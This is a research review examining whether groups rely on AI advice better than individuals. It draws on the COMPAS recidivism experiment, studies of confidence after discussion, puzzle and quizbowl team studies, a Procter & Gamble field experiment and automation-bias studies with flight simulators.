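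None of these explanations has been tested directly, but research on other kinds of joint decision offers some support for tiebreaking. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies of how consumers choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from a person. Consumers were less averse to the algorithm when deciding jointly than when deciding alone, which the researchers attribute to a stronger preference for neutrality. An algorithm can seem neutral because it does not belong to either side. But the effect was stronger when partners had different goals, so it may apply less to the 2023 groups, whose members all earned the same bonus for a correct answer. The studies also examined which source people preferred, not whether they accepted a particular recommendation.

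Experiments on second opinions, by contrast, add another person's view without requiring the two people to agree. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's judgement of every review. This reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, especially when the other workers often disagreed with the AI, and it did not significantly change accuracy. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results even when the researchers attributed the second opinion to another AI.

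The 2023 groups did the reverse and followed the AI more. In both experiments, this shift occurred largely regardless of whether the AI was right, and accuracy changed little. Lu and colleagues' results make it less likely that another person's opinion alone increases reliance on the AI. The need to agree is a more plausible cause, although the experiments also used different tasks, and judging a film review is much easier than predicting an arrest.

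Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, suggests that additional opinions can sometimes help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Some participants could choose when to ask for an additional opinion. Those who asked at least once over-relied on the AI less than comparable people without the option, and did not under-rely on it more, but only when the additional opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is weaker evidence than a comparison that includes everyone who had the option, because participants chose whether to ask. That broader comparison showed the same trade-off as the first two experiments.

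### Could tiebreaking account for the whole difference?

A simple model, not taken from Chiang and colleagues, can be used to estimate whether tiebreaking has a large enough effect to matter. Suppose each group member first decides independently whether to follow the AI, and follows it as often as people working alone do, which is 53% of the time when it is wrong and 63% when it is right. Groups of three then go with the majority. Pairs who agree give their shared answer, and pairs who split go with the AI.

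If each member follows the AI with probability *f*, a trio follows it when at least two members do, which has probability *f*³ + 3*f*²(1 − *f*). A pair follows it when at least one member does, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)². The 2023 results came from 49 trios and 43 pairs.

| | Follow the AI when it is wrong | Follow the AI when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 53% | 63% |
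| Trios, model | 54.5% | 69% |
| Pairs, model | 78% | 86% |
| 49 trios and 43 pairs, model | 65% | 77% |
| Groups, observed | 68% | 76% |

The combined figures are close to the observed ones, even though being in a group doesn't make anyone in the model trust the AI more. Almost all of the increase comes from the pairs. If pairs settled disagreements by tossing a coin instead, the same mix of groups would follow only 54% of wrong recommendations and 66% of correct ones, barely more than individuals do.

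The model also reproduces the small difference in accuracy. Its groups are right on about 59% of cases, compared with 57.8% in the experiment. Pairs in the model disagree on nearly half of all cases, and COMPAS is right on only about 55% of those, so deferring to it is only slightly better than chance. A more accurate algorithm would usually be a better tiebreaker, although it could still do poorly on the cases where people disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a second person settles disagreements between one person and an AI.

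Different behaviour can produce the same averages, so a good fit does not show that the model is right. The disagreement over the car theft took place in a group of three, where the model allows no tiebreaking. Since every group needed consensus, a lone member who agreed with COMPAS could hold out until the other two gave in. Suppose that trios follow the AI in about three quarters of the cases where only one member initially supports it, and that pairs that disagree choose at random. The combined rates are then 68% and 77%, which fit the observed figures slightly better than the first model.

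The assumption that members decide independently is also doubtful. Everyone in a group reads the same profile, and some profiles make the AI's answer look much more plausible than others. Even in the pilot, people largely agreed on a fifth of the cases. When members tend to agree, there are fewer ties for the AI to break. Suppose people follow the AI on 83% of one half of its wrong recommendations and 23% of the other half. The average is still 53%, but pairs follow wrong recommendations 69% of the time instead of 78%, and the mix of groups does so about 60% of the time. The first model would then explain only about half of the observed increase in over-reliance, and anchoring, reminders or the bandwagon effect could explain the rest.

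Using the same AI may also make people's judgements more alike. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) warns that shared decision aids can make predictions less diverse and so make group decisions worse. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices who had AI assistance during training shared more errors than those who had it during the task itself. In the second, novices who used AI at an earlier stage of the task shared fewer errors once they worked without it. Neither experiment exactly matches the situation of the 2023 groups, whose members had practised with COMPAS and could still see its predictions when they decided.

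Separating the results by group size would help compare the two models. In the first, pairs follow the AI on about 83% of all cases and trios on 63%. In the second, trios follow it on about 85% and pairs on 59%. Given how much reliance varied between groups, differences this large should be visible even with 49 trios and 43 pairs. Group size was not fully random, however, because the pairs were trios that had lost a member, perhaps partway through the task in some cases.

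Records of individual choices could be even more informative. Each member had to select an answer on screen before the group could confirm it. If the software saved those selections, they might show which groups were initially divided and whether those groups chose the AI's answer more often than majority vote or a coin toss would predict.

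## Does more confidence in rejecting wrong advice show better judgement?

When groups rejected a wrong COMPAS recommendation, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups may therefore be better calibrated when they decide against the AI. The evidence for this is weak, because groups' rejections were right only about half the time, no more often than individuals', and the wrong recommendations that groups rejected may have been easier to spot.

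### Confidence in right and wrong rejections

Groups were arguably better calibrated than individuals. Individuals were much less confident when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed with it, even when they were right to disagree. Groups' confidence did not fall in the same way, which is better calibration if right answers deserve high confidence. Individuals' lower confidence could matter in practice, because a doctor who correctly doubts a suggested diagnosis but feels unsure may not act on the doubt.

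But groups' confidence also held steady when they wrongly rejected a correct recommendation. Well-calibrated groups would be less confident when they wrongly reject advice than when they rightly reject it. Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals within each kind of outcome, but they do not report testing whether groups were more confident in their right rejections than in their wrong ones.

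Suppose a group is 80% confident in every rejection, while a lone person is 70% confident in right rejections and 50% confident in wrong ones. The group is more confident when it is right, but only the lone person's confidence helps distinguish right rejections from wrong ones, a property psychologists call resolution. The five-point scale in the 2023 experiment could show resolution but not measure calibration exactly, because a rating of "confident" does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

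The published rates do allow an estimate of how often each kind of answer was right. COMPAS was right on 17 of the 30 cases in the pool. Combining this with over-reliance and under-reliance gives:

| | Right when the answer matched the AI's | Right when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 61% | 49% |
| Groups | 59% | 50% |

Answers that differed from the AI's were therefore less likely to be right, for both groups and individuals, so individuals had good reason to be less confident in them. By this measure, the groups seem worse calibrated because their confidence stayed steady, although the percentages are approximate.

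### Which wrong recommendations groups rejected

Individuals rejected 47 of every 100 wrong recommendations and groups only 32, which could by itself raise the groups' average confidence.

Some of the AI's mistakes are easier to spot than others. A lone person may reject an obvious mistake with confidence and a less obvious one on little more than a guess, and both confidence ratings count towards the individuals' average. In a group, the less obvious mistake is more likely to divide the members, who may then settle on the AI's answer. That case is left out of the groups' average, which includes only rejected recommendations. This raises the groups' average even if being in a group makes nobody more confident about any one case.

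A simple calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose groups reject only the 32 most obvious mistakes, and that everyone who rejects these, alone or in a group, has an average confidence of 4.09. If individuals rate their other 15 rejections at 3.21, their overall average is:

(32 × 4.09 + 15 × 3.21) / 47 = 3.81

This reproduces the published difference without assuming that discussion affects confidence. A rating of 3.21 is close to the middle of the scale, which is plausible for a judgement that is nearly a guess. But the assumed gap of about one standard deviation between obvious and less obvious cases is large, and real groups would not sort cases so neatly. Selection could therefore explain only part of the difference.

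Chiang and colleagues conjecture that a member who strongly objects to the AI usually finds the case obvious. If so, this would also cause some selection, because groups' rejections would include an unusually large share of cases that somebody was already sure about before the discussion.

Members may also have agreed from the start. If divided pairs follow the AI, as in the tiebreaking model, a pair rejects a recommendation only when both members already want to. Each then learns that someone else reached the same view, which a person working alone cannot. This justifies only slightly more confidence on these cases. If two people judged independently and rejected recommendations as often as the individuals did, the AI would be wrong in about 55% of the cases that both rejected, compared with 49% of those that a single person rejected.

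### How reliable the difference is

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of a third of a standard deviation would mean that a randomly chosen group member was more confident than a randomly chosen individual about 59% of the time. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50%.

The adjusted *p*-value of 0.047 also depends on how the test treated ratings from members of the same group. Based on the published rates, individuals gave about 114 ratings after correctly rejecting the AI, and group members gave about 194, covering only about 77 joint answers. In a rough recalculation, the adjusted *p*-value is about 0.03 if all ratings are independent, about 0.07 if ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.12 if they are identical.

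Group members' confidence ratings probably depend on each other to some extent. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, recorded the confidence of 105 pairs before and after they exchanged views on general-knowledge questions. Partners' ratings quickly moved closer together, whether the partners talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings.

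A significant difference between groups and individuals in only one of four outcomes also does not show that the difference was larger there than in the other three. Supporting the claim about calibration would require a test showing that groups' additional confidence was greater when they rightly rejected advice than when they wrongly rejected it.

### What discussion does to confidence

Studies that did not involve AI give another reason for caution, because discussion often makes people more confident whether or not they are right. In *Does interacting with others make you more confident in your judgments?*, Gonzalez summarises three studies he published with Heath in 1995. In two of them, people discussed sports predictions with others before making their final decisions alone. The conversations raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or resolution.

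Heath and Gonzalez also used dilemmas about taking risks. People whose partners all disagreed with them often kept their choice and were no less confident in it, which is hard to explain if people use conversation mainly to collect information. The researchers propose that people become more confident because they have to explain their choice to others, and call this process rationale construction. In the third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position alone. This could apply to the 2023 groups, whose members often typed reasons into a chatroom, while individuals had nobody to persuade.

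*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) measured confidence on the same items before and after discussion. In the first experiment, 40 pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Each person first answered privately and rated the chance that the answer was right, from 50% to 100%. The partners then talked, agreed on an answer and separately rated their confidence in it. Half of the items were misleading, meaning most people chose the wrong line.

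| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 57.7% | 57.2% |
| Confidence when partners first agreed | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Confidence when partners first disagreed | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| Confidence on misleading items that the pair got wrong | 72.3% | 80.0% |

Confidence rose even when the partners had initially disagreed and when their joint answer was wrong. Each pair rated the same items twice, so a different selection of cases cannot explain the increase. However, the experiment had no comparison in which people reconsidered alone, so a second look at the lines may have contributed. A second experiment, with geography questions, found the same pattern. Confidence rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, with no significant overall gain in accuracy.

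The first experiment also shows how discussion can seem to improve resolution. On items that most people got right, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.27 for private answers and 0.47 for joint ones. On misleading items, it was −0.13 for private answers and −0.29 for joint ones, so pairs were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Koriat argues that discussion amplifies whatever tendency individuals already have.

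Other experiments found more useful effects. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, asked 16 pairs of men to say which of two brief displays contained a target. Each man bet between 20 pence and £1 on his own answer, and the pair then agreed on a joint answer and bet. Joint bets were larger when the partners had agreed and smaller when they had disagreed. The joint bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the bets of the partner who was worse at this, and about as well as the other partner's.

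However, agreement had the same effect on bets when the researchers secretly showed no target. Trusting agreement made sense on ordinary trials, because the software adjusted the difficulty to keep each man's accuracy at about 71%, and two people with that accuracy who judge independently are right about 85% of the time when they agree. The corresponding estimate for two people who both reject COMPAS was only 55%, so the same rise in confidence would be much harder to justify.

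Discussion can improve accuracy as well as confidence. Blanchard and colleagues found that working together raised confidence overall, and that pairs who talked gave the most accurate answers. The added confidence is therefore sometimes justified. It can also make estimates worse, as in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes, where pairs neglected outside advice that would have improved their estimates.

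### When the surer person is wrong

If one confident member often leads a group to reject the AI, the value of that confidence depends on how well it predicts whether the member is right. The best case for relying on confidence comes from *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Pairs of people looked for a faint target in one of two brief displays and discussed the trials on which they disagreed. When the two people had similar ability, the pair did better than its better member.

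The researchers explained the results with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are and use this to weigh their answers. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' sensitivities, meaning how well each detects small differences in contrast, the pair's best possible sensitivity is:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

For two equally good observers, this is about 41% higher than either one's sensitivity. If one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member. In a second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials, and most pairs whose sensitivities differed this much did worse than their better member. Pairs did no better than their better member when they could share only their choices. But they did improve on their better member when they could talk and never learned the right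 answers, as on the formal cases in the 2023 experiment.

The model assumes that people know how likely they are to be right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested what happens when they don't. He paired people who had worked alone and took the more confident person's answer to each item, after adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher confidence ratings in general. The pairs never discussed the items, so the results depend only on confidence.

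On perceptual items that most people got right, the surer person in each pair was correct 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the more accurate member. On items that most people got wrong, the surer person was correct only 19.9% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the less sure person. Koriat concludes that confidence follows what most people think, which is often but not always right. For example, when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer person is more likely to be wrong.

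The COMPAS cases may have included many of these misleading items. The pilot estimates imply that people working without AI were right on about 56% of the cases where COMPAS was wrong, but only 41% of those where it was right. So on average, most people's answers differed from COMPAS's whether it was right or wrong. If people were again more confident in the answer most people gave, a member who strongly objected to COMPAS would not be much more likely to be right than one who agreed with it. This is only an inference, because averages can hide large differences between cases.

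### Confidence after consulting AI

Discussion does not always make people more confident. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment that compared discussion with AI advice among about 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a recent share price chart for the chip company Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and then everyone revised their forecast.

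People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11 and became less accurate, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by an average of $2.20 and became more accurate. To measure overconfidence, the researchers counted forecasts that included decimals, which imply more precision than anyone could justify. People made more of these forecasts after using ChatGPT and fewer after talking to peers.

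This measure is crude, since people may have copied a precise number from the chatbot. Everyone also predicted the same share price on the same day, so one unexpected price movement could have reversed the result on accuracy. The ChatGPT model had no current market data, and no group discussed the chatbot's advice. The experiment therefore shows that talking to peers can make people more cautious, but it does not test how confident groups are when they reject AI advice.

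Five experiments with 3,132 people working alone show more directly how wrong AI advice can affect confidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI but only 6% when they could consult it.

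Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | Confidence | Right answers | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no AI | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| No payment, AI available | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| Payment, no AI | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| Payment, AI available | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

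Without payment, people with access to AI were about two and a half times as confident as people without it, and about a third as accurate. Part of the increase in confidence could be because people with AI withheld fewer answers, since people presumably felt unsure about the answers they withheld. But even if everyone without AI had rated their confidence in withheld answers at zero, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only about 36.

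In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as the COMPAS recommendation did. People withheld 35% of their answers without AI and 1% with it, or 39% and 7% when money was at stake. Participants in the 2023 experiment had to answer every case. Some individuals may therefore have rejected COMPAS on cases where they would have preferred to say "I don't know", which would lower their average confidence.

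The film experiments do not report confidence separately for people who rejected the AI's answer, but they show that high confidence alone is poor evidence of good judgement when AI advice is available.

### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could already partly check this with the 2023 data. Each of the 30 cases went to about 19 individuals and 18 groups. For each of the 13 cases that COMPAS got wrong, researchers could compare the confidence of the roughly nine individuals and six groups who rejected its recommendation. If groups were no more confident than individuals on the same case, their higher average would mainly reflect which cases they rejected. If they were more confident, that could still be because their members were unusually sure from the start.

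Ruling that out would require recording each member's private answer and confidence before the discussion, as in Koriat's 2015 experiments. Researchers could collect these after showing the AI recommendation, so that everyone still saw it from the beginning. Individuals would also answer twice, with the same time to reconsider, and some would write down their reasons. This would show whether thinking again or justifying an answer has the same effect as talking to other people.

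The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Groups' private confidence before discussion | Change after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of easier cases or surer members | Already higher than individuals' in the rejections that groups go on to make | Little change |
| Discussion builds confidence regardless of accuracy | Similar to individuals' | Rises in right and wrong rejections alike |
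| Discussion improves judgement | Similar to individuals' | Rises more in right rejections than in wrong ones |

More than one explanation could be true. The analysis would also need a multilevel model, which accounts for similarities between ratings from the same person or group. Pescetelli and colleagues used one for their pairs.

If people gave their confidence as a percentage, researchers could also score every answer instead of only the correct rejections. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is confidence as a fraction and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Among people who are right in half of their rejections, someone who is always 80% confident scores 0.34 on those rejections, someone who is always 60% confident scores 0.26, and someone who is 80% confident when right and 40% confident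 when wrong scores 0.10.

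## Do groups with AI outperform lone people with AI on other tasks?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence is limited. In an experiment with logic puzzles, groups using a chatbot were more accurate than individuals using it, and they less often gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. But the experiment had only about seven groups, and Chiang and colleagues found that groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. In a much larger experiment on product ideas, pairs with AI did about as well on average as individuals with AI. A quiz tournament provides detail on when teams accept and reject AI advice, but nobody in it worked alone.

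### Logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 multiple-choice puzzles, including anagrams and number problems. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the rest worked in person in groups of four. The chatbot was a mock-up whose answers and explanations the researchers had written in advance. It was right on 13 puzzles (68.4%) and wrong on six. To build trust, the researchers made its first nine answers correct.

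For each puzzle, everyone first had a minute to answer privately and rate their confidence. Individuals then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to decide on a final answer alone. Some groups, here called AI-first, also saw the chatbot's answer at this point, then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The discuss-first groups talked for one minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had one more minute to reach a final answer.

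Individuals were right on 69.1% of the puzzles, AI-first groups on 78.9% and discuss-first groups on 75.0%. Copying the chatbot every time would have scored 68.4%, almost the same as the individuals.

Natali and colleagues report less "automation bias" in groups than in individuals. They use the term narrowly, for cases where people abandon a right first answer and accept the AI's wrong one. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong first answer when the AI was right. Trust in AI rose among both individuals and group members, so greater distrust does not seem to explain the groups' advantage.

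### How strong the puzzle evidence is

The paper reports a total of 46 students, made up of 22 individuals and six groups of four, but its results fit seven groups, which would make 50 students. The statistical test for the AI-first groups uses 57 answers (three groups times 19 puzzles), and the test for the discuss-first groups uses 76 (four groups times 19 puzzles). The paper also gives an average of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per group, which matches 19 women and nine men in seven groups.

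The AI-first results contain a smaller mismatch. The paper reports that these groups' average number of errors fell from 8.3 to 3.7, but its accuracy figures imply a fall from 8 to 4. The difference is one answer in 57 at each stage and would not change the conclusions.

A bigger problem is that the researchers tested each condition only against the chatbot's 68.4% and never tested groups against individuals. None of the three differences from the chatbot was significant. The published figures allow a direct comparison, in which groups gave 102 right answers out of 133 (76.7%) and individuals gave 289 out of 418 (69.1%). A simple test of this difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.09.

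Even that calculation treats every answer as independent, as the researchers' own tests do. A group with one very able member would probably do well on many of the 19 puzzles, so its answers are not independent evidence about groups in general. With seven groups, one or two strong ones could account for much of the gap.

There is even less evidence on automation bias. Only six puzzles came with wrong advice, so the seven groups received it 42 times in total, and automation bias could occur only when a group had started with the right answer. The groups must have rejected at least 11 of those 42 wrong recommendations, because they gave 102 right answers and the chatbot gave only 91 on the same puzzles. Individuals must have rejected at least three of 132. The true numbers are probably higher for both, since people rarely accept every correct recommendation.

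The measure may also favour groups. For the AI-first groups, the researchers combined four private answers, weighted by confidence, whereas an individual's first answer is one person's view. If three people all start with the right answer and each has a 30% chance of giving it up when the AI disagrees, a majority will give it up only about 22% of the time, even if they never talk. Groups could therefore show less automation bias without any member being harder to mislead than a person working alone.

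### Whether discussion or the AI helped more

Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberating with peers helped performance most. The discuss-first groups allow a partial check of this because they gave a joint answer before seeing the chatbot's.

| Stage | Wrong answers out of 76 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined | 38 | 50% |
| After one minute of discussion | 32 | 58% |
| After seeing the AI's answer and discussing for another minute | 19 | 75% |

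Discussion alone removed six errors, and the step that introduced the AI removed 13. That step also included another minute of discussion, so the 13 cannot all be attributed to the AI. But these numbers don't support the claim that discussion helped most. Testing that claim would require groups that talked for the full two minutes without AI.

The same four groups would have made 24 errors if they had always followed the chatbot. They finished with 19, fewer than those 24 or their own 32, so they must have rejected at least some of the chatbot's mistakes. In the 2023 experiment, groups were barely more accurate than the algorithm.

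### Why puzzles might suit groups better

One likely reason is that puzzle answers, unlike predictions of rearrest, can be shown to be correct. The chatbot also explained its answers, while COMPAS gave only a prediction, so a group using the chatbot could look for a flaw in its reasoning.

Discussion helped less than this explanation would lead us to expect. If each member could solve half of the puzzles, independently of the others, and any solver could convince the rest, a group of four would solve 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The discuss-first groups reached only 58% after their first minute of talk. Perhaps everyone failed on the same puzzles, or a minute was too short to explain a solution. Some of the correct private answers must also have been guesses, which nobody could have defended.

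Answering privately first may also have mattered. Unlike the 2023 participants, Natali's students had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which made disagreements more likely to come out. But individuals also answered privately first, so this step can explain the gap between groups and individuals only if it helps groups more.

The groups also differed. Natali's students were on the same degree course and talked face to face, while the 2023 participants were strangers typing in a chatroom. Groups of four are also more likely than pairs to include someone who can solve the puzzle (94% versus 75% under the assumptions above). Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, they cannot show which difference reversed the result.

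### Seeing the AI's answer before or after discussion

AI-first groups scored four percentage points higher than discuss-first groups. Natali and colleagues suggest that discussing first may make a group more attached to its shared view and less open to the AI's answer. They also note that discuss-first groups had only one minute to consider the advice, while AI-first groups had two.

The difference is too small to support either explanation. Three more right answers from the discuss-first groups would have produced a tie. The AI-first groups also started ahead. Their combined private answers were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the discuss-first groups. From there, the discuss-first groups improved slightly more, by 25 points compared with 21.

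The order did seem to affect the kind of mistake people made. Natali and colleagues reported that members of discuss-first groups were less likely to abandon right answers for the AI's wrong ones, but more likely to keep wrong answers when the AI was right. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar trade-off. Delaying the AI's input and showing it only selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Whether a delay improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how much people's behaviour changes.

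### Quiz teams with two AI helpers

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced players of quizbowl, an academic trivia competition. Across two tournaments, 23 players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI helpers for every game. Entrants in an earlier competition had built the helpers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The question writers tried to make them hard for both people and AI.

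On bonus questions, the players first conferred and gave a joint answer without AI. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each helper, and agreed on a final answer. Researchers can compare the two joint answers to measure how a group changed its mind. The 2023 experiment had no joint first answer to compare.

Over 1,440 decisions, teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing answers from two AI helpers and 81.7% of the time afterwards. A helper picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. At least one helper was right in 77.6% of cases, so the teams did slightly better than someone who could always tell which helper to believe. They did so partly by working out new answers that neither they nor the helpers had given at first.

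The study had no solo condition, so it cannot show whether being in a team made people better at using AI. A lone expert with the same two helpers might have improved just as much.

Gor and colleagues count under-reliance only when a team started with a wrong answer, and over-reliance only when it started with a right one. By these definitions, teams failed to adopt an available correct AI answer 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. These rates cannot be compared with the much higher ones from the 2023 experiment, because those were calculated without considering first answers.

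The rates varied greatly depending on how the two helpers' answers compared with each other and with the team's. The rows below overlap because they group the same decisions in different ways.

| Team's first answer | AI answers | Team's mistake | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Helpers agreed | Kept its wrong answer | 0.7% | 417 |
| Wrong | Helpers disagreed | Kept its wrong answer | 6.2% | 581 |
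| Wrong | One shared the team's wrong answer, the other was right | Kept its wrong answer | 64.5% | 31 |
| Right | At least one shared the team's answer | Switched to a wrong answer | 0.5% | 604 |
| Right | Neither shared the team's answer | Switched to a wrong answer | 12.9% | 62 |

Teams were most likely to miss a correct answer when one helper had made the same mistake as they had. This happened in only 31 cases, but they accounted for about half of all under-reliance. Teams that were confident in their first answer kept it in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for teams that were unsure. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. An AI can also strengthen a group's mistake without having caused it, since these teams had chosen the wrong answer before seeing any advice.

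The over-reliance rates are best treated as approximate because the reported figures are inconsistent. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rises above 10% when the two AIs agree on a wrong answer, but their detailed results show none when the AIs agreed. The figure above 10% matches the 62 cases in which neither AI backed the team's right answer, and amounts to about eight mistakes. The counts also conflict, since the cases where teams began wrong and those where they began right add up to 1,664. There were only 1,440 decisions, and none can belong to both groups.

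All these teams discussed first, which usually did not stop them from using the AI. About half the time, they had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an AI answer. But teams that started out confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. If discussing first does entrench a group's view, as Natali and colleagues suggest, it may do so mainly for answers the group feels sure about.

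Teams that were better at quizzes were not necessarily better at using AI. Teams of middling skill best balanced the risks of relying on the AI helpers too little and too much. Some strong teams relied on them too little, and some weak teams too much. Gor and colleagues suggest that expertise makes teams overconfident in their first answers, but they also report that highly skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled ones. The study had only nine teams, which is too few to establish how skill affects reliance on AI.

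With practice, teams got better at picking the right helper when the two disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament, with the clearest gains on the hardest questions. This suggests they were learning which AI answers to trust. The 2023 groups had much less opportunity to learn this because they received no feedback on their six formal cases.

In another part of the game, the AI helpers could answer for the team without its approval, unless the team had muted them. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting helpers than they would have by leaving them active. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost the team points.

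### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports a preregistered field experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble employees. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants came up with five ideas for a real business problem, chose one and developed it into a proposal.

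Outside experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. The table shows each condition's average quality relative to individuals without AI, in standard deviations, and the share of its proposals that ranked in the top tenth.

| | Proposals | Average quality | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
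| Individuals with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A second person raised average quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation without AI, but by only 0.02 standard deviations with AI. One possible reason is that the AI supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Individuals without AI tended to propose ideas that reflected their own profession, technical or commercial, but this difference between professions disappeared among individuals with AI.

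A partner may still help people who have AI. A rough calculation from the experiment's published standard errors puts the benefit of adding a second person to an AI user between −0.20 and +0.24 standard deviations. The top of that range is as large as the benefit without AI. Pairs with AI produced about twice as many top-tenth proposals as individuals with AI, although this difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). A company looking for a few outstanding ideas might still prefer pairs.

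The experiment measured the quality of product ideas, not how well people reject wrong advice. None of the AI's suggestions was simply right or wrong, and participants could rewrite, combine or ignore them. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of over-reliance or overturning, and its results neither support nor contradict the 2023 findings on either.

The closest it comes is the step where participants chose one of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI. Choosing at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that AI feedback may be too agreeable, or that people are worse at judging ideas they did not fully develop themselves. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because their five ideas were better to begin with.

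Shaw and Nave found that people solving puzzles with a chatbot were more confident. At Procter & Gamble, however, participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than individuals without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their proposals were better.

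## Does a second person catch more of an automated system's mistakes?

In the COMPAS experiment, participants had to accept or reject the AI's answer in every case. Pilots and plant operators instead use an automated aid that monitors the instruments and announces problems, and they step in when it gets something wrong. In experiments, two people have often caught no more of the aid's mistakes than one, even though either could catch a mistake the other missed. One reason is that people check less when they know someone else is checking too.

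Research on this kind of work distinguishes two errors. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid's wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. Commission errors are a form of over-reliance. Omission errors had no equivalent in the COMPAS experiment because the algorithm always gave advice.

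### Crews in a flight simulator

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors with their colleagues in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, first describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

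The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, of which students followed an average of 3.92. Overall, students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 without it.

The second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. There were again six chances to make each kind of error. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors (31%) and 3.25 commission errors (54%), and having a second person did not significantly change either number.

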